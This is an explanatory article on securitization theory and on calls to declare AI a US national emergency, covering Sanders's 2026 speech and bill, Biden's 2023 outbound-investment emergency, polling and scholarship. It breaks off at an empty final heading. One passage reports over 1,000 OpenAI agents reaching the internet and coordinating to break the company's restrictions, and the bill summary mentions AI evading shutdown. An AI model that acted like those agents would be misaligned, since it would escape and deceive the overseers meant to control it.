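# Securitization theory and declaring AI a national emergency

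## What is securitization theory?

Securitization theory describes how an issue comes to be treated as a security matter and what changes once it is. A group of researchers in Copenhagen, now known as the Copenhagen School, developed it between the late 1980s and 1998. In their view, an issue becomes a security matter when someone with standing presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts measures outside normal politics to deal with it. Scholars of international relations have since applied the theory to migration, HIV/AIDS, transnational crime and the "war on terror", as McDonald recounted in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (2008). It is also relevant to proposals to declare artificial intelligence a national emergency.

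### The quarrel over the word "security"

For most of the Cold War, security specialists studied war and the military defence of states. As it wound down, some wanted the field to also cover poverty, migration and environmental damage, while traditionalists wanted to limit it to the use of force. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, traces the theory to this dispute. Ole Wæver, then at Copenhagen's Conflict and Peace Research Institute, was unhappy with how both camps framed the question.

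In the 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver observed that the people trying to widen the concept of security shared two assumptions with the establishment they criticized. Both sides thought that security exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is better. Wæver doubted both points. The peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg had built a concept of security on the human needs for survival, development, freedom and identity. Wæver argued that if the word covers all that, it becomes another name for whatever is politically desirable, and nobody can say what distinguishes a security problem from any other problem. Because of its history, the word also still brings to mind threats, defence and a state in charge of the response, however broadly people use it. Campaigners who called the environment a security issue to win attention for it might therefore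 also lead people to see it as a threat for the state to handle.

Wæver proposed studying what officials do when they call something a security problem. He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that people sometimes perform an action by saying something, as when they make a promise by saying "I promise". Philosophers call this a speech act. A speech act is neither true nor false, but it can fail, as when a passer-by with no authority to name a ship breaks a bottle against its hull. Wæver argued that calling something a security problem is also a speech act. The official who does it moves the issue into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means will stop the danger.

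Ole Wæver first sketched his idea of security as a speech act in a 1989 working paper. *Security* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, set out the full theory. It combined Wæver's idea with the five sectors into which Barry Buzan had already divided security: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. A security issue can arise in any of these sectors, but only when someone argues in terms of survival. This restriction was the reply to traditionalists who said a wider field would lose all coherence.

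### From a claim to extraordinary measures

The process starts with a securitizing actor, the person or body that makes the claim. This is usually a political leader or a government, though the 1998 book also allows for bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups. The actor points to a referent object, the thing whose survival is supposedly at stake. In military affairs this is normally the state, but in other areas it may be a nation's identity, an industry or an ecosystem.

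The speaker then claims that this object may not survive, which puts the issue ahead of all others. *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (Taureck, 2006) quotes the book's formula for this claim: "If we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant". The speaker does not have to use the word "security".

The actor makes this claim to an audience, which may be legislators, officials, the wider public or anyone else whose acceptance the actor needs. If the audience accepts the claim, the actor can take extraordinary measures, which break or suspend the normal rules. A government might restrict civil rights, use force, or withhold information that it would normally have to make public.

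A speaker who presents an issue as a security threat has made only a securitizing move until the audience agrees. In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", a line central to the review of the field in *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016). A senator who calls AI a national emergency in a speech therefore hasn't securitized it unless the people whose agreement counts accept the claim. Wæver had required less in 1995, when he wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". McDonald describes the later emphasis on consent as a shift in the theory, or possibly a tension within it. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) leans towards tension and finds both ideas on a single page of the 1998 book. Scholars still argue about who the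 audience is and how anyone can tell that it has agreed.

Sources also differ on whether emergency measures must actually follow. In the 1998 book, the claim only has to resonate enough to make emergency measures *possible* to justify, whether or not a government then takes them. Taureck, however, lists emergency action itself among the steps of a successful securitization. Many more cases count as securitizations under the first test than under the second.

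The Copenhagen School also places issues on a scale. An issue is non-politicized when the state leaves it alone and nobody debates it in public. It is politicized when it is part of ordinary public policy, with governments making decisions and spending money on it and opponents able to contest what they do. It is securitized when people treat it as so urgent that those ordinary procedures no longer bind. Issues can move in either direction along the scale, and some later writers add riskification, the management of a danger through lasting rules. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, notes an ambiguity in the 1998 book, which presents securitization both as an extreme form of politicization and as a departure from normal politics. The two descriptions are compatible, since a securitized issue gets more attention than other issues but is less open to debate.

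France's response to the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015 shows how the parts of the theory fit together. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for beginners, analyses the speech in which President François Hollande said that France was at war. Hollande was the securitizing actor, and the referent object was France, its people and their liberty. He presented the Islamic State group as a threat to the whole world, called its destruction a necessity, and announced border controls and a state of emergency. In the following months he stepped up air strikes in Syria, and the security forces used controversial new powers at home. E-IR counts this as a successful securitization. It probably was one, but the measures themselves are used as evidence that the audience consented, and a president can sometimes act before knowing who agrees. A parliamentary vote or a run of opinion polls would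 be better evidence of consent.

Hollande's state of emergency was also a legal emergency, a status proclaimed by an authorized official or legislature that makes particular powers set out in law available. Securitization theorists use "emergency" in a political sense, to mean a shared acceptance that ordinary rules may be set aside. Either can occur without the other. A government may invoke an emergency statute over something that hardly anyone regards as a matter of survival, and an audience may let a government break rules without any proclamation.

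### What helps a claim succeed

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde named three "facilitating conditions", which they adapted from Austin's work on why some speech acts succeed and others fail.

- **The form of the claim.** It has to follow what the authors call the grammar of security. The speaker describes a threat to survival and a point after which it will be too late to act, and then offers a way out.
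- **The speaker's standing.** Audiences already accept some people as voices on security, and those people begin with an advantage. The condition concerns the relationship between speaker and audience, so the same official may carry weight with one group and none with another.
- **Features of the threat.** Some dangers are easier to present as matters of survival than others. McDonald glosses this as historical resonance. An army massing on a border needs little explanation, whereas a danger without precedent gives the speaker less to point to.

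These conditions make success more or less likely but do not determine it. Wæver noted that a state invoking security must also have the means to block the development it objects to, such as an adequate army or a police force willing to act, and enough legitimacy to use them without provoking wider opposition.

Wæver's main example of failed securitization is Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades, the communist governments there had treated unwelcome change as a threat to the survival of the political order, which gave them a pretext for acting against anyone who pushed too far. According to Wæver, when the final crisis came, support had collapsed within the elites themselves, and no one wanted to come forward and call for order. The episode also shows that invoking security is risky. Wæver compares it to raising a bet, because the speaker turns one dispute into a test of the whole order and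 stands to lose more than the original dispute.

This reading of 1989 is persuasive but retrospective. Wæver concedes that the collapse surprised analysts of speech acts along with everyone else. McDonald complains more generally that the original theory left both the audience and the facilitating conditions so undeveloped that they hardly belong to it. The three conditions help to organize, more than explain, the reasons one description of a threat catches on in a particular country and another does not. Other researchers think the emphasis on speech is misplaced and focus on the daily routines of police and border agencies.

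### What the theory leaves open

Securitization theorists study what happens when people accept a claim about a threat as a matter of survival, and they set aside whether the claim is true. Governments can securitize a minor danger, and a real one can go unsecuritized for years. Nothing in the theory implies that threats are imaginary, though this is a common misreading. E-IR states that a scholar who says European governments securitized the Islamic State group is not denying that the group exists or organized attacks. Wæver says the lack of hostile intention behind environmental damage makes it no less serious.

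Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an overview of the theory, compares road accidents with terrorism. Accidents kill far more people each year, yet governments have treated terrorism, at least since September 2001, as grounds for mass surveillance, suspended rights and war. The comparison shows that the number of deaths alone cannot explain this treatment. That doesn't make the treatment wrong, because terrorists mean to kill and may find ways to kill more, which a government could reasonably take into account. E-IR goes further and says that the politics of counterterrorism magnifies the threat out of proportion to the deaths terrorism causes. That may be right, but it is a judgement about the size of the danger and needs evidence from outside securitization theory.

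Taureck argues that securitization theory lets an analyst trace who securitized what and with what effect, but that whether they should have done so is a separate question. Some critics reply that the analyst cannot be so detached, because writing about an issue as a security matter may help make it one. Taureck accepts that this can happen but denies that it makes the analysis less useful.

### Why Wæver preferred desecuritization

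Wæver generally favoured desecuritization, which means returning an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary politics. In the 1998 book, he and his co-authors described security as "a failure to deal with issues of normal politics". Hansen traces this preference to the Cold War. Dissidents and social movements in Eastern Europe needed a way to change their societies without provoking a security response from their rulers. Western supporters of détente, the easing of tension between the two blocs, tried to reassure those rulers and move disputes into talks on trade, culture and human rights, an approach for which Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!"

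One reason for the preference is that those in charge can change the rules partway through a political challenge by labeling it a security problem, and Wæver thought it hard to prevent them from doing so for their own ends. Secrecy makes the problem worse. Hansen points out that citizens might want to end an emergency if they knew what the government knew, but the emergency may keep them from learning it.

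The other reason is that the security label can lead to the wrong remedies. Wæver made this argument about the environment, drawing on several writers who shared the worry. Richard Moss had warned that centralized state action suits an armed attack, where military and intelligence bodies must take charge, but is poorly suited to most environmental problems. Daniel Deudney feared that talk of national security would encourage people to divide the world into "us" and "them". A country that looks abroad for the source of a threat may also overlook its own pollution. Buzan thought it might be better in the long run to make producers and consumers account for environmental costs than to give the state emergency powers modelled on war.

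Buzan also granted that the word "security" mobilizes people. Critical Legal Thinking reports that some critics want governments to securitize the climate crisis to mobilize people this way, because they consider it too dire for ordinary politics to handle. Wæver answered that the slogan works well as drama but may do harm later, through the practices that develop around it. Whether the benefits outweigh the harm is an empirical question that his essay does not settle.

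Hansen explains that an official cannot desecuritize an issue, or return it to ordinary politics, simply by announcing that it is no longer a threat, because the announcement keeps everyone talking about threats. People have to start discussing the issue in other terms.

Wæver also did not think desecuritization was always right. At the end of the 1995 essay, he allowed that securitization may at times seem necessary. He had in mind politicians after the Cold War who invoked the danger of a fragmented, warring Europe to hold the continent together. In later work that Hansen quotes, he wrote that some prospects are worrying enough for a responsible person to securitize "in order to block the worst". He offered no general rule for recognizing such prospects. He thought that each situation calls for a choice, and that the people who make it are responsible for the consequences.

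## Does calling AI a national emergency make it one?

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, AI becomes a national emergency in US law only if the president declares it one. The president also names the statutes whose special powers the government will use. In securitization theory, whether AI becomes an emergency in the political sense depends on the audience. The legal and political answers can be very different, as two American cases show. On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a widely reported speech that changed no law. More than three years earlier, President Joe Biden had formally declared an emergency that partly concerned AI. It is still in force but gets very little attention.

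### Sanders's speech

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, told the Senate that "in my view AI is a national emergency" and asked Congress to act at once. Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that a senator has no power to declare a national emergency. He could only try to persuade people, which in the theory's terms makes him a securitizing actor making a securitizing move.

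According to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Sanders named several things that AI might harm, including jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. His greatest concern was that AI might escape human control and "threaten the very existence of humanity". This claim follows the grammar of security most closely, and its referent object is humanity as a whole. The worries about jobs and privacy are familiar political complaints, and a listener could share them while finding the extinction claim far-fetched.

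Sanders said he was no expert and relied on the standing of people who are. His prepared remarks, previewed that morning in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026), cited the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on the risk of extinction, and also cited company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He also pointed to recent outages that had disrupted banks, air travel, email and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency, and suggested they might be the start of a wider breakdown. President Donald Trump had said the outages didn't worry him, and his administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks, so the officials best placed to confirm that part of the threat had already played it down.

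Much of the speech sounded more like a campaign for consumer safety. Sanders said the authorities would investigate a company whose toys killed children and close a restaurant that made customers sick, but that Congress lets companies release AI without basic safeguards. His ally Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, had made a similar comparison with food trucks. Their complaint that AI isn't held to rules other products already have to meet is closer to riskification than to a demand for emergency powers.

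The measures Sanders wanted are in a bill that he and Casar announced on 3 September. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarize its terms:

- **A ban.** Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence. The bill's definition covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
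- **A pause.** Developers of advanced AI would have to stop until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models.
- **Penalties.** A company that broke the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person up to 20 years in prison.
- **Diplomacy.** The United States would seek international agreements against superintelligence and use tools such as export controls to stop its development elsewhere.

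The new regulator would be a cabinet-level agency advised by a board of AI experts. Its staff would monitor the most advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as evading shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The summary includes no role for the armed forces or the intelligence services. People who call AI an emergency are therefore not necessarily asking for a security agency to take over. The bill does borrow from security law in one respect, since Sanders and Casar liken its prison terms to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

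Sanders and Casar tied the bill to particular events when they announced it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, recounts how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, reached the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Examples like this make the threat easier to picture than a warning about a future machine would.

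No vote followed the speech. The bill had been with the Senate Commerce Committee since September without any action. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January. Gioino expects him to chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee, where he could hold hearings on AI. He would still need votes from colleagues who have so far not acted on the bill.

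### The emergency already in force

On 9 August 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14105, published in the Federal Register as *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023). He found that "countries of concern" were making rapid advances in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and were using them to gain military advantages. He called this an "unusual and extraordinary threat to the national security of the United States", said that some American investments risked making it worse, and declared a national emergency to deal with the threat. The government listed only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern.

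The emergency therefore concerns a rival's progress in AI and two other fields, and what that rival might do with it. Biden's examples were better weapons and code-breaking. The referent object was the nation's security, but he did not claim that the country's survival was at risk, and he said nothing about AI escaping human control. A president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" before using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets presidents restrict dealings with foreigners. A strict follower of the Copenhagen School could conclude that Biden declared a legal emergency without making a full securitizing move.

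The 1977 act also requires the threat to come wholly or largely from abroad. That requirement suits an emergency about China but fits poorly with the danger Sanders described, much of which comes from companies in California. A president who shared his fears would probably need other statutes, or a new one.

Biden had the Treasury, a civilian department, write the rules in consultation with the Commerce Department and others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), the rules bar Americans from making the investments that officials consider most dangerous and require them to notify the Treasury of some others. Shares traded on a stock exchange and certain smaller stakes in investment funds are exempt. The Treasury can cancel a prohibited deal or force the investor to sell, and it can also exempt a deal in the national interest.

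Biden gave the security agencies a supporting role. He told the Treasury to consult the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence about the military uses of each technology, and to send him yearly assessments through the national security adviser. Although the work had a military purpose, the Treasury carried it out, and it moved slowly for an emergency. It invited public comment on its plans, and the rules took effect on 2 January 2025, almost 17 months after the declaration.

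The effects have been modest so far. In the programme's first 21 months, officials received about 100 notifications, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That figure excludes any deals that investors abandoned because of the ban, which may matter more. In July 2026 the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 because a subsidiary had not reported a $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics firm.

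An emergency under the 1976 act lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Biden issued a notice on this one in August 2024 (Falls Church News-Press, 2024). Trump renewed it on 6 August 2025 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency*, 2025) and again on 3 August 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency*, 2026), changing only the dates in the notice. Presidents have kept other emergencies going for much longer. Biden's is number 77 in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), and the first, which Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979, is also still in force.

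Few people seem to have noticed the latest renewal. A week after publication, the notice had 664 page views on the Federal Register's website. Page views are a crude measure, since people may have read about it elsewhere, but press coverage also suggests that the emergency has received little attention. An Associated Press report from October, ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), traces the investment programme to Biden's order without mentioning that he had declared an emergency. A Congressional Research Service overview written for legislators also omits the declaration.

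In December 2025 Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which puts the two-tier system into ordinary law for seven years and extends it to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains that the Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new rules and that the existing ones apply until then. This interim period may be one reason Trump renewed the emergency even though the act had already passed.

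The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. Currently, whether an AI investment is illegal depends on what the system is for or how much computing power went into training it. The proposal would bar Americans from investing in a covered foreign company that develops any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). The Treasury now calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, so its ban on investing in "super intelligence" would cover far more systems than Sanders and Casar have in mind.

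### Whose acceptance counts?

Sanders had an audience of millions but no power to act, while Biden could act without persuading anyone first. Both cases fit poorly with securitization theory, which makes securitization depend on the audience's consent. Scholars have argued for two decades about who that audience is.

In *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005), Thierry Balzacq made an influential criticism of the Copenhagen School, which had compared claiming a threat to making a promise. He thought it was more like persuading. Someone who argues for war has persuaded nobody until some listeners change their minds. Whether they do depends on what they already fear, what is happening around them, and how much power each side has. A skilled speaker fits the claim to those circumstances.

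Both American cases support Balzacq's view that context matters. Sanders spoke a few weeks after the outages, and a month after an election in which voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, which AI runs on. He called that result "an unmistakable message". Before Biden's order, some members of Congress had been looking for ways to limit American investment in China since 2016, but their colleagues weakened or dropped the proposals in 2018, partly under pressure from business. By 2023 the argument was familiar in Washington, and Biden used emergency powers to do some of what Congress had declined to do.

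Drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to the theatre, Mark Salter proposed dividing the audience into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings. Each has its own expectations, so a claim can succeed in one and fail in another. Sanders's warning has strong support among some prominent scientists, sympathy from much of the public, and little support so far from the Senate as a body. Biden's order belonged mostly to the technocratic setting, where Treasury officials, investors and their lawyers worked out what it required.

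In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka object that Salter does not connect these settings, which makes it hard to trace how agreement in one of them turns into policy. They advise analysts to look for the "enabling audience", the one that gives somebody the power to act. They also cite Paul Roe's work on Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003, which separates moral support from formal support. Tony Blair lacked moral support because he had not won over the public, but he had formal support because Parliament voted for the war.

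In Roe's terms, Sanders may have a good deal of moral support, but his enabling audience is a majority in both chambers plus the president, or two-thirds of each chamber if the president vetoes the bill. Trump's lack of concern about the outages suggests that he would be hard to win over. Biden needed no new vote because Congress had consented in advance when it wrote the emergency powers into law in the 1970s, without knowing what later presidents would use them for.

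In *Agents without Agency* (2016), Adam Côté reviewed case studies and found that audiences question claims, bargain over them and change the result, although theorists had tended to treat them as passive. Congress acted this way when, two years after Biden's order on investment, it kept his basic design but added countries, technologies and exemptions.

Wæver has accepted part of the criticism. Balzacq and his co-authors quote him as saying that the term "audience" needs "a better definition and probably differentiation". This concession doesn't settle how much agreement is enough.

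### Why concern is not consent

Polls in 2026 showed widespread public unease about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data reported on in November, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

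These numbers suggest that many Americans would listen to a claim like Sanders's. They don't show that Americans accept extraordinary measures, because none of the questions were about such measures. A person can think AI is moving too fast and want better safety tests, more research or a slower rollout in schools. Someone "somewhat concerned" about human survival may still oppose 20-year prison sentences for developers, or may not trust any government to decide which systems to ban. People also have other concerns, and a poll on AI alone doesn't show what they would give up to deal with it.

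A poll that tested consent would have to name the measure and its drawbacks. It might ask whether the government should halt the training of advanced models even if people lost jobs or China caught up, and whether the president should be able to order this without a vote in Congress. Someone could easily say yes to the first and no to the second. That difference matters for the theory because only the second question is about setting normal rules aside.

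The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac polls also came out before Sanders spoke, so they cannot show that he persuaded anyone. At most, they describe the public mood when he spoke.

Votes are better evidence than polls, because voters choose an actual measure. Giella reports a Gallup finding that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, and the November ballot measures show that many were willing to act on that view. But those voters used an ordinary democratic procedure to restrict construction, and they may have been more concerned about the buildings than about human extinction. The votes show that people will accept limits on the AI industry, but provide little evidence about whether they would support emergency powers.

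### Three tests of success

One way to judge a securitizing move is by whether its audience accepted it. Sanders has not succeeded by this test, because Congress has not agreed to his bill. He gave the speech only recently, though, and the new Congress may respond differently. Biden's order is harder to classify. Congress endorsed its investment limits in 2025, but only after they had taken effect, and legislators can support such limits as sensible economic policy towards a rival without believing that the country's survival is at stake.

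Another test of securitization is whether policy changed. The political scientist Nicole Jackson suggested this test in a study of trafficking in Central Asia, which Balzacq and his co-authors describe. Anyone can check it. Biden's order meets the test, since Americans now have to report or avoid investments that they could once make freely. Sanders's speech does not meet it so far. But policy can change by degrees, as Balzacq and his co-authors note. A reporting duty that produces about 100 notifications in 21 months is a much smaller change than a halt to AI development, and the test does not distinguish between them. Policies also change for reasons unrelated to security.

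The most demanding test of securitization is whether a government broke or suspended the rules that would otherwise apply. Biden used emergency powers to restrict investments after Congress had failed to do so. But Congress had given presidents those powers, and the Treasury then followed the usual steps for making a regulation. By this standard the order is at most a mild case of securitization, and it has become milder now that the programme has its own statute.

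If Congress passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the president signed it, the government could shut down companies and imprison developers, a far more drastic response to AI than anything in Biden's order. By the same test, however, these measures would be ordinary politics, not extraordinary measures in the Copenhagen School's sense, because legislators would have followed normal procedure. Analysts who look for changed policy rather than broken rules would still see an unusually forceful securitization of a technology.

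## Is AI presented as a threat to the nation or to humanity?

Politicians, officials and scientists mean different things when they call AI a security threat. Biden's 2023 order on investment concerned what China might do with AI, whereas Sanders feared that AI itself might escape human control. Others worry mainly about criminals or terrorists using AI. These claims differ on what needs protecting and from what, so they make different measures look reasonable.

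| Claim | Referent object | Source of danger | Measures the claim favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival state will lead in AI | The nation, or an alliance such as "the free world" | The rival's government | Export and investment controls, tighter security at AI companies, faster development at home |
| People will misuse AI | The public and the services it depends on | Criminals, terrorists, hostile governments | Safeguards in AI models, screening of orders for DNA, policing |
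| AI will escape human control | Humanity | AI systems and the companies that build them | Limits on development or a halt to it, preferably by international agreement |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly distinguishes the people who create AI-related threats from AI as a threat in its own right.

A person can believe all of these claims, and some measures address more than one of the threats. A company that guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, keeps them from both rival governments and terrorists. But someone who mainly fears that China will take the lead may think it reckless to halt American development, while someone who mainly fears losing control of AI may think it reckless to speed up.

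### How Americans describe the danger

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization", then counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

They distinguished two ways of speaking about security. In threat-based talk, an identifiable enemy is about to do harm, and the matter is too urgent for ordinary procedures. In risk-based talk, harm might come from many sources, often without any enemy, and regulators have to manage the conditions that make harm possible.

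Government texts contained both risk-based and threat-based language. Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe AI, which is separate from the investment order, was mostly risk-based. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised the president and Congress, was mostly threat-based. "Regulation" made up 20.3% of the codings in Biden's order and 3.3% in the commission's report, while "militarization" made up 1.6% in the order and 10.7% in the report. Across all 25 texts, "adversary" appeared together with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

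Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference comes largely from each institution's purpose. They also consider politics, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they call that evidence inconclusive. A simpler explanation is each document's topic. The highest share for "militarization", 43.7%, came from *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a report by the Congressional Research Service. The service is a civilian body, but a report on that topic would discuss the armed forces at length whoever wrote it. Twenty-five texts are too few to separate the effect of the institution from those of the president and the topic.

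The scientific groups mostly presented AI as a threat to humanity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued statements in Oxford, Beijing and Venice that warned of catastrophic risks and called for international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class these statements as risk-based because the scientists wanted governments to manage the danger through lasting institutions.

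A one-sentence statement issued by the Center for AI Safety in 2023 has been classed as threat-based. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The classification is debatable because the statement names no enemy and proposes no particular measure. AI can also be presented as a danger to humanity without sounding like an emergency, or as a danger to the nation without involving an enemy.

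These results don't show how often officials discuss AI as a security issue. The researchers chose government documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so they would have missed most of what officials say about AI and schools, hospitals or taxes. Even in this selection, two of the 25 texts contained no security argument.

### What governments mean by "safety"

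*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's order on safe AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Guo and Zhang used software to map which terms appear within 15 words of each other.

Two common words will often appear close together by chance. Guo and Zhang corrected for this with a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

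NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / (−log₂ P(x, y))

Here P(x) is the share of 15-word windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means they only appear together.

In the EU texts, the term closest to "safety" was "health", at 0.52. In the American texts it was "robustness", at 0.38, followed by "reliability". The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability", at 0.24. Guo and Zhang also looked for terms with links to other well-connected terms. These concerned certification in the EU, fields such as education and employment in the United States, and AI-generated content and its labelling in China.

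Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. Governments that all endorse "AI safety" may therefore mean different things by it. Guo and Zhang call this problem "structural incommensurability" and think it makes coordination much harder than a dispute over rules or values would.

The warning is useful, but the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. "Finance" ranks among the most influential American terms although it occurs only six times. Safety and security overlap in China partly because Chinese has one word for both. Trump revoked Biden's order on safe AI in January 2025, so the American results partly describe a policy that has ended. Governments that use "safety" differently could still agree on something specific, such as a test of whether a model helps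 people make biological weapons.

Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have securitized AI. Yet the leading terms in their results are about rights, testing, labels and certificates, and none refers to a rival state or human extinction. These texts read more like regulation than a response to an emergency, though defence documents would probably look different.

Earlier research on China found more open talk of security. In a 2021 study, Jinghan Zeng argued that the central government had securitized AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng traced this to old anxieties about technology, the leadership's concern for its own survival and competition with other great powers. He also warned that securitizing AI could undermine China's AI goals. The study came out before ChatGPT and before China's rules on generative AI, so it describes the policy's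 origins better than its current form. Still, it shows that a government can use talk of a threat to speed up a technology's development.

### Does the EU practise riskification?

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, used "riskification" to name a way of handling danger that the Copenhagen School had not described. Other writers had suggested that risk was becoming the new form of security, and that exceptional measures were becoming permanent to deal with dangers that might never materialize. Corry replied that threats and risks require different kinds of politics.

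A threat is a direct cause of harm, whereas a risk is a condition that makes harm possible. For example, a hacker attacking a hospital is a threat, and the hospital's outdated software is a risk. The hospital needs to stop the hacker now, but it must keep updating its software for as long as it has computers. Corry therefore associated riskification with long-term precaution and treated it as separate from securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells instead call it "risk-based securitization", which blurs Corry's distinction.

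The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly fits Corry's description. The Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. Most uses face few or no duties, some are banned, and companies must show that high-risk systems meet the rules before selling them. Legislators focused on conditions such as poor data and weak human oversight, named no enemy, and wrote rules meant to last.

However, the AI Act's bans look more like a response to a threat than a way of managing risk, although they cover particular uses and went through the ordinary legislative process. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the rules on general-purpose models, which legislators added during the negotiations, are inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. Whether the strictest of those rules apply depends partly on how much computing power was used to train a model,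 which is only a rough guide to the harm it might do. The Act also exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it provides little evidence of how European security agencies treat AI.

The Act could also be seen as ordinary politics. Guo and Zhang liken the EU's idea of AI safety to the rules for machinery and medical devices, which hardly anyone would call security policy. In the scheme Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use, ordinary politics weighs a danger against other goods, while riskification adds safety margins because the danger is uncertain. The Act does some of both. Riskification describes it better than securitization does, but it differs little from normal product regulation.

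*Politics for the day after tomorrow* (Methmann and Rothe, 2012) found that apocalyptic images were common in global climate debates but usually led to risk management rather than extraordinary measures. Sanders's language about human existence might have the same result for AI, even if it persuades people.

### Why is it hard to securitize a threat to humanity?

In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) explained why the Copenhagen School had mostly studied states and similar groups. Such groups easily come to see each other as threats, while someone warning of a danger to the whole world has trouble finding an audience. Humanity also lacks the outsiders that a nation can define itself against.

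Buzan and Wæver nevertheless thought their theory had neglected what happens above the level of the state, and they introduced the term "macrosecuritization" to describe it. The Cold War is the usual example. Leaders on each side presented the other as a danger to a whole way of life, and many local conflicts became part of that larger struggle. The referent object of a macrosecuritization is bigger than a state but doesn't have to include everyone. "The free world", for example, leaves out the people on the other side.

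Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied cases in which the referent object is all of humanity. In his dissertation, he examined why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against dangers that could destroy civilization. A memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reprints his summary of it.

His answer starts from the absence of a world government. Nobody has the authority to speak for humanity or the power to protect it, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Their leaders hear competing accounts of what is at stake. If they come to see the danger as one to humanity, they may be able to agree on a response. If they see it mainly in terms of national security, they will put their own country's power first. Sears thought that three conditions decide which account prevails:

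- **The balance of power.** Leaders are more fearful of rivals when the distribution of power between states is unstable.
- **Domestic groups.** Some of the people pressing their views on a government have more influence than others, and they have interests of their own.
- **Leaders' beliefs.** Presidents and prime ministers differ in what they find threatening.

According to Sears, attempts to protect humanity fail when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". His three in-depth case studies cover atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the treaty against biological weapons, and AI since 2014.

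### The failure of international control in 1946

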